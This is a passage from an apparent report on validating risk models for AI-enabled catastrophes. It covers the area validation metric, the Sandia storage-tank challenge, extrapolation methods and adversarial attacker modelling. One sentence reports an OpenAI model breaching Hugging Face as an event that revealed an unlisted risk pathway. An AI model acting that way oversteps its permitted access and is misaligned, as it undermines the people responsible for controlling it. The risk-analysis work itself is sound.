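The volunteers did better than the model predicted, so all of this error is in one direction. If the same error carried over to the skill step in the running example, which is a large assumption, that step's upper limit would rise from 0.20 to 0.40. The upper limit on the total would then be 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.016 a year instead of 0.008, which is above the tolerance limit of 0.01. An error of 0.05 would be enough to reach that limit.

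Sorting the lists discards which prediction belonged to which task. If the observed shares had been 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the area would have been zero, even though the model had ranked the tasks in the wrong order. U-pooling avoids this loss when the model predicts a full distribution for each test. The analyst finds the percentile at which each result falls in its own predicted distribution. If the model is right, the percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the area between their curve and a perfectly even one measures the error. If the percentiles are instead spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, because the predictions are too high, the area is 0.25 out of a possible 0.5. U-pooling can therefore detect a model that is always too high or always too low, but Ling and Mahadevan note that it does not work for models that predict only a single number for each test.

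### Separating the directions and allowing for small samples

Underestimating a danger is worse for a safety decision than overestimating it, but the basic metric treats the two errors alike. Two of Choudhary's co-authors, Ian Voyles and Christopher Roy, developed a modified version that calculates separate areas for the parts of the graph where observed values are higher than predicted (d⁺) and where they are lower (d⁻).

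The modified metric also multiplies the error by a safety factor, Fₛ, because a few tests may not reveal how wrong the model is. After some rearrangement, the formula for how far to move each edge of the p-box is:

- Lower edge: (d⁺ − d⁻)/2 − Fₛ(d⁺ + d⁻)/2
- Upper edge: (d⁺ − d⁻)/2 + Fₛ(d⁺ + d⁻)/2

With a safety factor of 1, the lower edge moves down by d⁻ and the upper edge moves up by d⁺, so the adjustment equals the measured error. A larger factor moves both edges further out by equal amounts. For k observations, Choudhary and colleagues set the factor to 1.25 + 3.3/∛k, which is 4.55 for a single observation and falls towards 1.25 as k grows.

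The three results in the invented example give a factor of about 3.54. With d⁺ = 0.2 and d⁻ = 0, the lower edge moves down by 0.25 and the upper edge moves up by 0.45. The skill step's range widens from 0.05–0.20 to 0–0.65, with the lower edge set to 0 because a probability cannot be negative. The range for the total becomes 0 to 0.026. More than a third of that upper limit comes from the safety factor rather than the measured error. Nobody has checked whether a factor chosen for engineering tests suits trials of AI systems.

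Some evidence suggests that the modified metric works when data are scarce. *Assessment of Model Validation, Calibration, and Prediction Approaches* (2019) compared it with the original metric, an engineering standard and a form of Bayesian calibration. In the study, a detailed simulation of an aircraft wing section stood in for reality, so the right answers were known, and a much simpler model was used to predict them. The modified metric generally did best with few data or large extrapolations, which is clearly the situation for AI catastrophes. Bayesian calibration did best when plentiful data covered the whole range of interest. However, the study covered only one aerodynamic problem and came from Virginia Tech, where Voyles and Roy developed the metric.

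### The storage-tank problem

In 2014, Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, held a workshop where teams of engineers worked on the same invented problem. A company stored a "mystery liquid" under pressure in 450 tanks. During routine testing, the measurements from one tank exceeded a safety specification, although no tank had ever failed. The teams had to estimate the probability of failure and advise the company on whether to replace the tanks. Failure meant that the greatest stress in a tank's wall exceeded the metal's yield strength, the stress at which it deforms permanently, and the probability of failure had to be below 0.001.

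Choudhary and colleagues had data from only six tanks. The simulation Sandia supplied covered the cylindrical part of a tank but not its rounded ends, and assumed undamaged walls of uniform thickness. Nobody had studied how much error these simplifications caused.

Some of the uncertain inputs, such as the height of the liquid, were known only within limits, while others, such as the gas pressure, varied randomly. The team drew 50 sets of values for the first kind and combined each with 200 random draws for the second, making 10,000 runs of the simulation. Each of the 50 sets produced a probability curve for the greatest stress, and the outermost curves formed the p-box. Fifty sets will rarely include the worst combination of inputs, so this box was probably a little too narrow.

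Measuring the model's error was harder because the tests recorded only how far the tank walls moved, not the stress in them. The team ran the simulation 125 more times to work out how movement relates to stress, then converted the measurements. It took five converted values from each of two tests, which had different pressures, liquid levels and liquid compositions. It then used u-pooling to translate all ten values to a single place on the tank under a common set of conditions.

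The ten resulting "experimental" stresses therefore came partly from the model being tested. If the simulation misrepresents how movement relates to stress, the comparison cannot reveal that error.

The comparison gave d⁺ = 2,210 pounds per square inch (psi) and d⁻ = 20.7 psi, so nearly all of the error came from stresses higher than the model had predicted. With a safety factor of 2.72, the team reported a model-form interval of −1,878 to +4,067 psi. The published formulas give a slightly wider interval when applied to these rounded figures. The interval extends far below −20.7 psi because the safety factor widens it in both directions.

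The team also added an allowance for numerical error, which arises because the simulation divides the tank wall into a grid and solves its equations only approximately. This allowance was 24.1% of the stress and the largest source of uncertainty in the analysis. But finer grids always gave lower stresses, so the team applied the allowance only to the lower edge of the p-box, where it could not raise the upper limit on the probability of failure.

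The final result was a probability of failure between 0 and 0.0034. The upper limit was more than three times the permitted 0.001, and the team concluded that the tanks were not safe.

The tanks failed the requirement because the analysis included the measured model error. A reader can check this by moving the team's published fit to the upper edge of the p-box back by 4,067 psi and repeating the last step. The upper limit then drops to about 0.0003, so an analysis that covered only the uncertain inputs would have found that the tanks met the requirement.

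The last step is open to question. Choudhary and colleagues took the upper limit from the point where the highest stress curve crosses the lowest strength curve, which is not the probability that stress exceeds strength. For those two curves, that probability is about 0.0002 if stress and strength are independent, and could be as high as about 0.006 if their dependence is unknown. The tanks fail the requirement only in the second case, so the verdict depends on what is assumed about dependence as well as on the model's error.

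Choudhary and colleagues do not claim that the total uncertainty is "a certain bound". They stress that their conclusion depends heavily on the yield strength, for which they had ten measurements from a single tank.

### Other teams' answers

*The 2014 Sandia V&V Challenge Workshop and the ASME VV&UQ Journal* (Hu, 2015) lists the answers of six teams that worked from the same data and simulation.

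| Team | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| A | 0.0075 |
| B | 0.0068, with high uncertainty |
| C (Choudhary and colleagues) | 0 to 0.0034 |
| D | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, with 99% confidence |
| E | 0, with low credibility for the simulation |
| F | None, because the data were too poor |

The highest answer is about 15 trillion times team D's. Hu reports in a poster about the event, *The 2014 Sandia V&V Challenge Workshop*, that participants also disagreed about whether to replace the tanks. Some were in favour, some were against, and some were unwilling to decide.

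A team could calculate a low probability without believing the tanks were safe. In *Surrogate-Based V&V*, Beghini and Hough (2014) calculated a probability of zero but advised against relying on it, because the program crashed for some input values and they had not spent enough time comparing its predictions with the field tests. They wanted to ask for resources to improve the model and the data before anyone based a decision on the result.

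Hu thought that the problem had no "right" answer and that all six responses were valid. That is generous to team D, whose 99% confidence is hard to reconcile with the other results. In *Summary of the 2014 Sandia V&V Challenge Workshop* (2016), Schroeder, Hu and colleagues reviewed the five responses that teams went on to publish and found significant differences at every stage, including in how the teams used the data and the model.

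Differences this large are a warning for anyone estimating AI risk. The tank teams had a well-understood physical system, a working simulation and real tests to copy their methods from. An AI analyst who measures a model's error will have to make at least as many choices about which data to use and how to convert them. It would be sensible to have two or more teams measure the error separately and keep the envelope of their results, because one team's figure does not show how much it depends on that team's choices.

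### Objections to the metric

The area validation metric has no natural threshold above which an engineer should reject a model, which Ling and Mahadevan count as a disadvantage. For example, Kersting and Kohler's two models of the suspension system had areas of 0.00084 and 0.00152. The first model is evidently better, but an engineer can't tell from these figures whether it is good enough to use. *Validation metrics for deterministic and probabilistic data* (2019), a Sandia paper, says more broadly that metrics for comparing probabilistic data are hard to interpret and their results hard to defend.

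The tank analysis suggests a good reply to this objection. Choudhary and colleagues didn't have to decide whether an error of 2,210 psi was acceptable in itself, because they added it to the prediction and compared the result with the failure limit. Similarly, an error of 0.2 in the running example is too large because it brings the total to 0.016, but the same error might not matter in a pathway with much stronger defences. Other metrics also require judgement. Ling and Mahadevan describe one that gives the probability that prediction and observation differ by less than some tolerance. This is easier to interpret, but someone still has to choose the tolerance. The objection does apply to anyone who reports a small area as proof that a model is "validated" without saying what decision the model is for.

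Another objection is that the metric often ignores the shape of the distributions. If the two curves do not cross, the area between them equals the difference between their means. *On the Application of the Area Metric to Validation Exercises* (Eça, Dowding and Roache, 2022) shows that this can happen even when the means are close. In a standard engineering example about how far a loaded beam bends, a difference of only 8.4% between the predicted and observed means made differences in shape almost irrelevant.

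They propose adding a second term. The analyst shifts the predicted curve until its mean matches the observed mean, measures the area left between the two curves, and adds it to the difference between the means. In the invented trial, the means differ by 0.2. Shifting the predictions up by that amount gives 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The observed values are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, so the remaining area is about 0.07. The total error is then about 0.27 instead of 0.2, which raises the upper limit on the yearly risk from 0.016 to about 0.019.

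This addition seems worthwhile for catastrophe risk, where extremes matter more than the average. A model that gets the mean right but predicts too little variation will miss the rare cases in which an AI system is unusually helpful to an attacker. The modified metric's safety factor partly protects against this, but only by widening the range by an amount unrelated to the shape of the data.

The most troubling objection is that noisier test data can make a model look better. Suppose a model predicts success rates of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 for three tasks, when the true rate is 0.4 for all of them. With accurate tests, the area between the predicted and observed distributions would be 0.13. If measurement error instead produced results of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the area would be zero and the model would look perfect. According to slides from Sandia National Laboratories, matching distributions indicate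 a perfect model if the spread in both comes from real variation in the system, but the model probably has some error if the spread only reflects ignorance about a single true value.

Noise in the observations does not always make a model look better. It adds to the area when the model's predictions are accurate, and it cannot hide a large error in one direction. If the true success rate in the volunteer trial were 0.5 for every task, the predictions of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 would have an area of 0.2, the same as with the more scattered results of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The metric's insensitivity to shape is an advantage here. Standard statistical tests are more vulnerable to noise because they divide the gap between prediction and observation by the amount of scatter. With a single observation, a gap of two standard deviations is just large enough to reject a model at the usual 5% level, but if noise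 doubles the standard deviation, the model easily passes with the same gap.

Analysts can account for noise by representing measurement error as a range around each result, which turns the observed curve into a p-box. This represents the data more faithfully, but it can make the problem worse. When either side of the comparison is a p-box, analysts usually count only the area where the two do not overlap. Vague data or a vague prediction will overlap with almost anything, which can make the measured error small. Ferson (2008) points out that a prediction's value to an engineer depends on its precision as well as its accuracy. Analysts should therefore report the width of both p-boxes alongside the area.

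Better data are the more reliable remedy. Ling and Mahadevan restrict their discussion to tests with limited measurement error, because poor data provide hardly any information about whether a model is valid. Trials of AI assistance may often not meet that standard. If only ten volunteers attempt each task and the true success rate is 0.5, the observed rate will typically differ from it by about 0.16. Observed rates of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 could then come from three equally difficult tasks. With 100 volunteers per task, the typical difference falls to 0.05, and results that far apart would almost certainly reflect real differences between the tasks.

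## Extending measured error to catastrophes that have not happened

A measured error holds for the conditions of the tests. Engineers call the range of conditions in which they have compared a model with observations its validation domain, and an AI catastrophe lies well outside it. Volunteers in a trial spend a few hours on harmless tasks, while a group planning mass harm might work in secret for months against people trying to stop it. An analyst who adds the trial's error to the skill step assumes that the model is no more wrong about the group than about the volunteers.

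Engineers have the same problem whenever they cannot test a system in the conditions that worry them. *A comprehensive framework for verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification in scientific computing* (Roy and Oberkampf, 2011) gives examples of model-form uncertainties that are hard even to identify, including assumptions about hostile surroundings, damage or misuse, and predictions about a whole system from data on its parts. An estimate of AI catastrophe risk involves all of these.

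### Fitting a trend to the error

Roy and Oberkampf measure a model's error under several test conditions, fit a trend, extend it to the conditions of interest, and add a margin. If the trend gives an error of d̂ there, with a 95% prediction interval of d̂ ± P, the allowance for model error is max(d̂, 0) + P. A prediction interval is meant to contain a single new result, so it is wider than a confidence interval for the average.

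In an invented example, researchers test AI assistance on tasks that take a skilled person 1, 4 and 16 hours. The success rates exceed the model's predictions by 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, respectively. The skill in the running example takes 64 hours, a length nobody has tested. The last column of the table adds the error extended to 64 hours to the skill step's upper limit of 0.20 and recalculates the yearly risk.

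| Assumed pattern | Error at 64 hours | Upper limit on yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Equal increase each time the length quadruples (a straight line) | 0.27 | 0.019 |
| Quadratic curve through the three results | 0.35 | 0.022 |
| Doubling each time the length quadruples | 0.40 | 0.024 |
| Equal increase for each extra hour | 0.66 | 0.034 |

All four patterns come within 0.02 of every measured error, so the three results give almost no reason to prefer one to another. Two are straight lines that differ only in whether the analyst measures length in hours or quadruplings.

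The choice does not affect the decision here, because every row is above the tolerance limit of 0.01. It could affect the decision if defences were better. If they failed at most 18% of the time, the first row would be 0.0084, below the limit, and the doubling row would be 0.0108, above it.

With three results, the margin P covers this kind of doubt, as intended. For the first row, P is about 0.47, so the full allowance is 0.74 and the yearly risk could be as high as 0.038. That is close to the 0.04 we would get if AI always supplied the skill, so the analyst has learned almost nothing about 64-hour tasks from the tests.

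More tests would narrow the margin without showing which pattern the errors follow. Suppose the researchers ran ten tests at each length and found the same average errors, with a standard deviation of 0.05 among tests of the same length. The prediction interval around the straight line would then run from 0.15 to 0.38. This would exclude the 0.40 expected from doubling, even though the results would still be too scattered to rule doubling out. The interval accounts for scatter around the line but is valid only if the line continues.

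A recent method extends the error of a p-box in a similar way. It builds on conformal prediction, in which analysts hold back some data, measure how far predictions miss it, and widen later predictions enough to cover a chosen share of cases. The usual guarantee requires new cases to resemble the old ones, so it does not apply to extrapolation. *Conformalised Imprecise Inference for Robust Extrapolation Under Limited Data* (Chen and Ferson, 2026) therefore makes the widening depend on distance from the training data. The method calculates the area metric for a set of calibration points, fits upper and lower curves to show how the metric changes with distance, and uses the upper curve beyond the edge of the training data. The final p-box encloses every distribution within that error of the original prediction.

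Chen and Ferson tested the method on eight standard datasets, holding out the cases furthest from the centre of the data. Their p-boxes covered essentially all of these cases in every dataset. One of the two comparison methods covered only 15% of them in the Boston house-price dataset.

This is less impressive because the boxes were wide. For the distant cases, Chen and Ferson report average widths between 1.2 and 242 times the range that holds the middle 90% of the data. The widest boxes, for a dataset on ship propulsion, were nearly as wide close to the training data, so distance was not the main cause of their width. The other comparison method already had full coverage of the distant cases in five of the eight datasets.

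These tests do not prove that coverage will hold elsewhere. The method assumes that error depends on distance and that the fitted curve continues beyond the data, the same assumption as in the table. For AI, an analyst would also have to decide how to measure the distance between a volunteer's task and an attack.

### Adding a discrepancy term

Kennedy and O'Hagan's discrepancy term puts the error into the model's equation:

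observation = model prediction + discrepancy + measurement noise

They treat the discrepancy as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves. The discrepancy takes similar values under similar conditions, and the values become less closely related as the conditions differ more. Analysts usually centre the process on zero, meaning that before seeing any data they expect the model to be right on average.

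That works well between data points, but beyond them the expected discrepancy returns to zero. With a standard process whose correlation fades over about one quadrupling of task length, the invented errors give an expected error of 0.14 at 64 hours and 0.03 at 256 hours. The measured errors rose with every test, yet the method predicts that the error will shrink on longer tasks. If the analyst also sets the size of the process from the three results, the 95% range at 64 hours reaches only 0.31, below the 0.40 that doubling would give.

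*Learning about physical parameters* (Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan, 2014) uses a deliberately simple example, a machine whose output is supposed to equal its efficiency times the effort put in. The machine actually loses some output, and the loss grows with effort. Its true output at effort x is 0.65x/(1 + x/20), where 0.65 is the true efficiency.

An analyst who ignores the loss and fits the simple model to plentiful, accurate measurements at efforts from 0 to 4 gets an efficiency of about 0.57. At an effort of 2, the model predicts an output of 1.13, close to the true 1.18. At an effort of 6, outside the data, it predicts 3.40, but the true output is 3.00. More measurements over the same range would make the analyst more certain of 0.57 without reducing this error.

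In O'Hagan's slides *Inverting Imperfect Model* (2015), adding a zero-centred discrepancy term broadened the estimate of the efficiency, but the estimate still missed the true value. The measurements show only the sum of the model and the discrepancy, so a high efficiency with a large loss fits them about as well as a low efficiency with almost no loss. Their predictions differ only at efforts that nobody has measured. O'Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, concludes that discrepancy is easy to handle when interpolating but needs care and thought when extrapolating.

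An analyst who has reason to expect a rising trend can use one in place of the zero centre. That would work better for the invented errors, but the answer at 64 hours would then depend on the trend, and the analyst would again have to choose a row in the table.

### Knowing why the model is wrong

Researchers can fit a discrepancy term to volunteers' success rates by comparing those rates with predictions, but they have no observed catastrophes to which they could fit a second term. Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues (2014) point out in *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* that the first term cannot simply replace the second, because nothing connects the two.

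Their solution is to put the error inside the part of the model that causes it, so that it affects both the observed quantity and the predicted one. They set several conditions for trusting the result:

- A well-established theory, not in doubt under the new conditions, connects the parts of the model.
- The less reliable parts stay within the range in which analysts have fitted and tested them.
- All the available data, including those used for fitting, are plausible results of the model once its uncertainty is included.
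- The tests are sensitive to whatever the prediction is sensitive to.

The second condition is less restrictive than it sounds, because a part of a system can stay within its tested range even when the whole system does not. For example, engineers can predict how an untested building will respond to a load if the strain on its materials stays within the measured range.

Oliver and colleagues demonstrate the approach on a weight attached to a spring and a damper, which slows the weight down. They have position measurements for masses of 1 and 2, and want to predict the maximum speed for a mass of 5. The model treats the damping as constant, but in the simulated "reality" it changes as the damper warms up.

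Oliver and colleagues consider three analysts who have the same measurements but know different things. The first trusts the model and fits it to the data for mass 1. The errors are small, but some measurements would be almost impossible if measurement noise were the only source of error, so they reject the model for extrapolation. The second analyst knows that the damping is wrong but not why, and they conclude that this analyst cannot extrapolate with confidence, however well the model fits.

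The third has noticed that the damper gets warm. A heavier weight loses energy more slowly, so the damper's temperature, and therefore the damping, should vary less. When Oliver and colleagues fitted the model to each mass separately, the standard deviation of the damping did fall, from 0.041 for mass 1 to 0.023 for mass 2. An error allowance based on the lighter mass should therefore be more than wide enough for a mass of 5, and the true maximum speed was within the predicted range.

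The second and third analysts use the same equations for the model and its error, but the third is justified in extrapolating because they have an explanation of the error that passed a test.

Knowing why the model errs could also help with the 64-hour task. Suppose the researchers find that volunteers get stuck once in the 1-hour task, twice in the 4-hour task and four times in the 16-hour task, and that the model underestimates how often AI gets them unstuck. The error is then 0.05 for each time volunteers get stuck. If experts can show that the 64-hour task has five points where volunteers get stuck, the error should be about 0.25, and if it has eight, about 0.40. The researchers would no longer be choosing a curve by eye, but they would still need to test the explanation on other tasks.

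AI risk models do badly on the first condition. In the damper example, the trusted theory is Newton's second law. The nearest equivalent in the running example is the rule that the probability of all three events equals the probability of an attempt, times the probability that AI supplies the skill given an attempt, times the probability that defences fail given both. That rule is always true, but it doesn't restrict the values of the three probabilities. No comparable law describes how attackers behave. The method of Oliver and colleagues can therefore help with a single step if researchers understand what causes the error in that step, but it cannot justify a prediction for the whole pathway.

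### Certifying a limit without a trend

Analysts can also calculate the worst case among all the patterns that the evidence allows, instead of choosing one. Owhadi, Sullivan and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification*, begin with every combination of system behaviour and input probabilities that fits the available information. They then calculate the lowest and highest probability of failure in that set. They certify the system as safe if the highest is within the tolerance limit, and declare it unsafe if the lowest is above the limit. Otherwise, they classify the result as "cannot decide".

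The main example is a steel ball fired at a steel plate, where failure means that the ball does not pierce the plate. Given the average hole size, the independence of the inputs, and how much each input can change the result, a standard inequality gives an upper limit of 66.4% on the probability of failure. The best possible limit from the same information is 43.7%. Knowing the exact formula for hole size lowers it to 37.9%, and also knowing that the ball always strikes at 30 degrees lowers it to 28.0%. If all the inputs were known to be uniformly distributed over their ranges, the probability would be 3.8%. Better mathematics produced only the first reduction, from 66.4% to 43.7%, and the rest required more knowledge or more assumptions.

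The certificate is valid only if reality belongs to the set. In the running example, the certificate depends on assuming independence, which gives an upper limit of 0.008. Without that assumption, the limits are 0 and 0.10, and the answer changes to "cannot decide".

For untested conditions, an analyst can include a limit on how far the model may be from reality, but needs a basis for that limit. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, the analyst can avoid extrapolating by setting the skill step to 1. The pathway then stays within the tolerance limit as long as a group tries with probability at most 0.10 and defences then fail with probability at most 0.10. Evidence for defences that good may be easier to get than evidence about what AI can do in a 64-hour task, though the defences would have to hold against a group that already has the skill.

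Owhadi and colleagues use the same calculations to choose experiments. They work out which results would be possible if the system were safe and which if it were unsafe, and prefer experiments for which the two ranges hardly overlap. In the running example, with the other two ranges unchanged, an experiment showing that the skill step is at most 0.25 would prove that the risk is within the limit. An experiment showing a higher value would not prove the pathway unsafe, because the other two probabilities might be low. A result that none of the allowed combinations could produce would prove that some assumption was false.

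### What AI observations can test

Jackson and colleagues propose partial validation, which checks individual components of a risk model. They describe it as a concrete but underexplored line of research. The table shows which steps of the running example different kinds of observation could test.

| Observation | Step it can test | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled trials with novices | AI supplies a missing skill | Volunteers are not attackers |
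| Cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks) | AI supplies a skill; defences fail, if the range includes defenders | Covers only the networks simulated |
| Incident counts | A group tries; defences fail | Unreported attacks; unclear role of AI |
| Near misses | Defences fail, once a group has the skill | Few good records |
| Predictions registered in advance | Whichever step the later study measures | Needs a study that matches the prediction |

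Controlled trials match the step of the risk model they test more closely than other evidence does. Jackson and colleagues mention studies in which novice hackers attempt a challenge with unrestricted access to an AI model, so that researchers can measure how much the AI helps them. They recommend comparing the results with the risk model's estimates before using those results as inputs, which keeps validation separate from calibration. Such trials may also become the only source of a baseline, because attacks carried out without AI will be harder to find as AI spreads into ordinary work.

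A small trial can rule out a high success rate. If 11 volunteers attempted a task with AI and all failed, the 95% upper limit on their success rate would be 0.24, just below the 0.25 needed for a certificate. The weak point is applying that limit to people unlike the volunteers. A group with months to spend, some training and a strong motive might succeed where all 11 failed, and testing a thousand similar volunteers would not address that.

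Cyber ranges come closer to real conditions than benchmarks, and Jackson and colleagues regard the UK AI Security Institute's ranges as a step in the right direction. Ranges can also test the steps of an attack together. Oliver and colleagues describe a pyramid of experiments, with many cheap tests of single parts at the bottom and a few expensive tests of nearly complete systems at the top. A full attack on a defended range belongs near the top. It could show whether AI that supplies the skill also weakens the defences, which separate tests of the two steps would miss. No equivalent test exists for whether a group would attempt an attack.

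Incident records cover real attackers, but they are much harder to interpret. Public databases of software vulnerabilities usually do not record whether AI was involved, even when other sources confirm that it was, and estimates of damage vary widely between sources. Murray and colleagues describe a 2025 analysis by Rodriguez and colleagues that used more than 12,000 real cyber incidents involving AI to help select typical attacks. Experts then identified the steps that took at least 10% of an attacker's resources, and the team measured how much AI reduced the cost of those steps. This is useful evidence about where AI helps, but an analyst would need a further assumption to turn a reduction in cost into a probability of success.

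The absence of catastrophes is also evidence. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk of such attacks. This bound is loose, because ten years without an event are compatible, at the 95% level, with a yearly probability as high as 0.26. Supporting a limit of 0.01 would take about 300 years without an event, and the risk would have to stay constant throughout.

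Near misses accumulate faster than catastrophes. If 29 groups that already had the necessary skill tried to cause mass harm and defenders stopped them all, the 95% upper limit on the chance that defences fail would be just under 0.10. Jackson and colleagues say that such events are not well documented. The records would also over-represent attempts that defenders could easily notice, which makes defences look better than they are.

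Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions before trials of AI assistance in cyberattacks begin, and expect this to be perhaps their least noisy check. An analyst who has already published a range of 0.05 to 0.20 would find it harder to explain away a result of 0.35. Murray and colleagues also suggest checking predictions against data from companies that track cyberattacks. One of their models predicts that double-extortion ransomware, in which attackers lock a victim's files and threaten to publish them, will rise substantially once AI can solve all the tasks in BountyBench. They expect the rise to be large enough for those companies to detect.

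A rise in the attack figures would support the model less strongly than the lack of a rise would count against it. Murray and colleagues warn that it is hard to attribute a trend to a particular level of AI ability, because attackers use many systems at once and those systems improve while the attack figures change. They advise recording what the best open and closed models can do at each date. A registered trial with a comparison group avoids most of this problem, so it seems the better place to start.

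### What validation can and cannot correct

Engineering validation can correct the skill step more easily than any other part of the running example. Researchers can repeat trials, vary the length of the task, look for the cause of any error and widen the range accordingly. They can test defences in some of the same ways, by using simulated networks or checking whether suppliers stop suspicious orders. Incident counts may be good enough for estimating the probability that a group attempts common cybercrime, but they are of little use for mass harm, where attempts are rare and the people involved hide their intentions.

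Correcting each step separately still leaves the dependence between steps untested, and only observations that cover several steps at once can reveal it.

None of these methods can test whether the list of pathways is complete. Each compares a model's prediction with a measurement, and the model predicts nothing about pathways it omits. Even if the measured error were zero for every listed step, an unlisted pathway could put the total risk far above the tolerance limit. Oliver and colleagues acknowledge this limitation even for physical systems. If an unrecognised phenomenon affects the prediction but not the tests, analysts cannot detect that anything is missing or that their tests were inadequate.

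Observations can still expose a missing pathway by accident, as the OpenAI model's breach of Hugging Face did for the running example, but a person has to notice the event and recognise that it does not fit the pathways already in the estimate.

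## Accounting for adaptive attackers and changing capabilities

A model can pass every available test and still become wrong later, even if its steps and input ranges were right when the analyst wrote them down. Attackers, who may be people or AI systems, respond to defences, and AI capabilities change after the analyst has finished the estimate.

### When attackers change their plans

Suppose a group in the invented example has two routes to the same catastrophe and makes an attempt with probability 0.10 a year. An attempt succeeds with probability 0.08 on the first route and 0.06 on the second. The 0.08 matches the high end of the original estimate (0.20 × 0.40). The group takes the first route, so the risk is 0.008 a year.

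Defenders then halve the chance of success on the first route, from 0.08 to 0.04. A model in which the group always takes that route now gives a risk of 0.10 × 0.04 = 0.004 a year. But if the group switches to the second route, the risk is 0.10 × 0.06 = 0.006 a year, a reduction of a quarter rather than a half. Blocking the first route completely would reduce the risk no further.

The defence did not increase the risk here because the group was already using its best route. But groups can be wrong about which route is best. If the second route really succeeded with probability 0.12 and the group had ignored it out of habit, a defence that made the group switch to it would raise the risk to 0.012, above the tolerance limit.

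Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, object to treating the probability of an attack like the probability of an earthquake, because attackers can use information, including the defender's own estimates. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who sees the ranking might avoid the top two, because defenders will have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they probably wouldn't work. The two attacks the experts ranked highest would then have a probability of zero. Another attacker might copy whichever attack the experts thought most likely to succeed, in which case a random ranking would have been just as accurate.

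Defenders could avoid both problems by keeping the ranking secret. Secrecy does not help in another example from the same authors, where an attacker can carry out only one of two plans. Plan A would work with probability 0.3 and plan B with probability 0.6, and a successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can spend the whole budget defending against one plan, which cuts the deaths from it to 100,000, or split the budget, which cuts the deaths from either plan to 200,000.

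If the attacker can't investigate the plans in advance, they will choose B. Concentrating the defence budget on B then saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average, compared with 480,000 for splitting it. If the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, and falls back on A if it won't, concentrating on B still saves 540,000 lives on average, but splitting the budget now saves 576,000. The better defence therefore depends on what the attacker can learn, which the two success probabilities don't include.

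The attacker's research also raises the chance of a successful attack from 0.60 to 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.72, although neither plan has improved. Brown and Cox suggest that the risk is lowest when the attacker can investigate both plans, because the attacker will sometimes call off the attack, but on their own numbers the chance of a successful attack is still 0.72 in that case. An AI system could therefore raise the risk substantially just by helping a group find out which of its plans would work, and a trial that measured success on one fixed task would miss this effect.

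Past attack records can also be misleading. Brown and Cox describe a hypothetical record in which type A attacks have succeeded about four times as often as type B attacks.

| Attackers (invented) | Type A successes | Type B successes |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

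Both elite and ordinary attackers succeed about twice as often with type B as with type A. Type A looks more dangerous in the bottom row only because elite attackers have mostly chosen it. A defender who sees only that row would strengthen the defences against type A. If the new defences pushed everyone towards type B, each group's success rate would roughly double.

Brown and Cox recommend listing the attack probabilities that are consistent with what the defender knows, then choosing the defence whose worst result is least bad. This suits a bounded estimate, because the upper limit is already meant to cover the worst case. The analyst must still list the attacker's options, and any option missing from the list belongs in the leak term.

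### The dispute over the bioterrorism assessment

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed a risk assessment of terrorist attacks with 28 biological agents. It used an event tree, a diagram that traces an attack step by step. Experts supplied probabilities for the terrorists' choices of agent and target. A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the work in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). The committee concluded that the probability of an intelligent adversary's choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input". It advised DHS to correct the assessment's deficiencies before basing decisions on it.

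In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, five members of the committee (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) explain the criticism with an analogy to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They argue that experts would have given a small probability to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and another small probability to it choosing planes, and that multiplying the two would have made the risk look insignificant.

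Any one detailed scenario should have a small probability, but an analyst can add up the probabilities of many scenarios. Averaging over targets is a serious error when the attacker will look for the weakest one. Suppose an attack would succeed with probability 0.01 at each of 99 targets and 0.5 at one other. An attack on a random target would succeed with probability of about 0.015, while an attacker who finds the weak target would succeed with probability 0.5, more than 30 times as high.

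Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt defended the usual approach in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2008), a note they wrote for DHS. They accepted that attack probabilities depend on defences, and proposed estimating the probabilities for a baseline set of defences and reassessing them whenever the defences change. Of the seven risk experts they polled, five agreed that event trees are useful for terrorism risk, and the other two wanted to supplement event trees with other methods, not replace them. The poll is weak evidence about the 2006 assessment itself, because the experts answered about the method in general and did not necessarily know how DHS had used it.

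Ezell later objected that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts cannot account for knowledge they do not have.

Reassessment would work in the two-route example if the experts remembered to include the second route. It gets harder when a defender wants to compare dozens of defences, because experts would need to give a new set of attack probabilities for each. A model that calculates the attacker's choice can produce these automatically, which seems the best argument for the committee's position. The committee also based its verdict on other faults, including mathematical errors and needless complexity, so the verdict alone doesn't show whether fixed attack probabilities can work.

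### Modelling the attacker's choice

Game theory is one way to make the attacker's choice an output of the model. Game theorists usually look for an equilibrium, a set of plans in which no player would gain by changing only their own. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, object that this generally assumes players know one another's beliefs, which is unrealistic when attackers hide theirs. They also think game theory tends to recommend expensive protection against opponents who are less ruthless or calculating than it assumes.

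Adversarial risk analysis models a conflict from one player's point of view. The defender's analyst writes down the attacker's decision problem and puts a probability distribution on each unknown in it, such as the attacker's goals and beliefs. A computer then draws one possible attacker from those distributions, finds that attacker's best option, and repeats this many times. The estimated probability that the attacker will choose an option is the share of draws in which that option is best.

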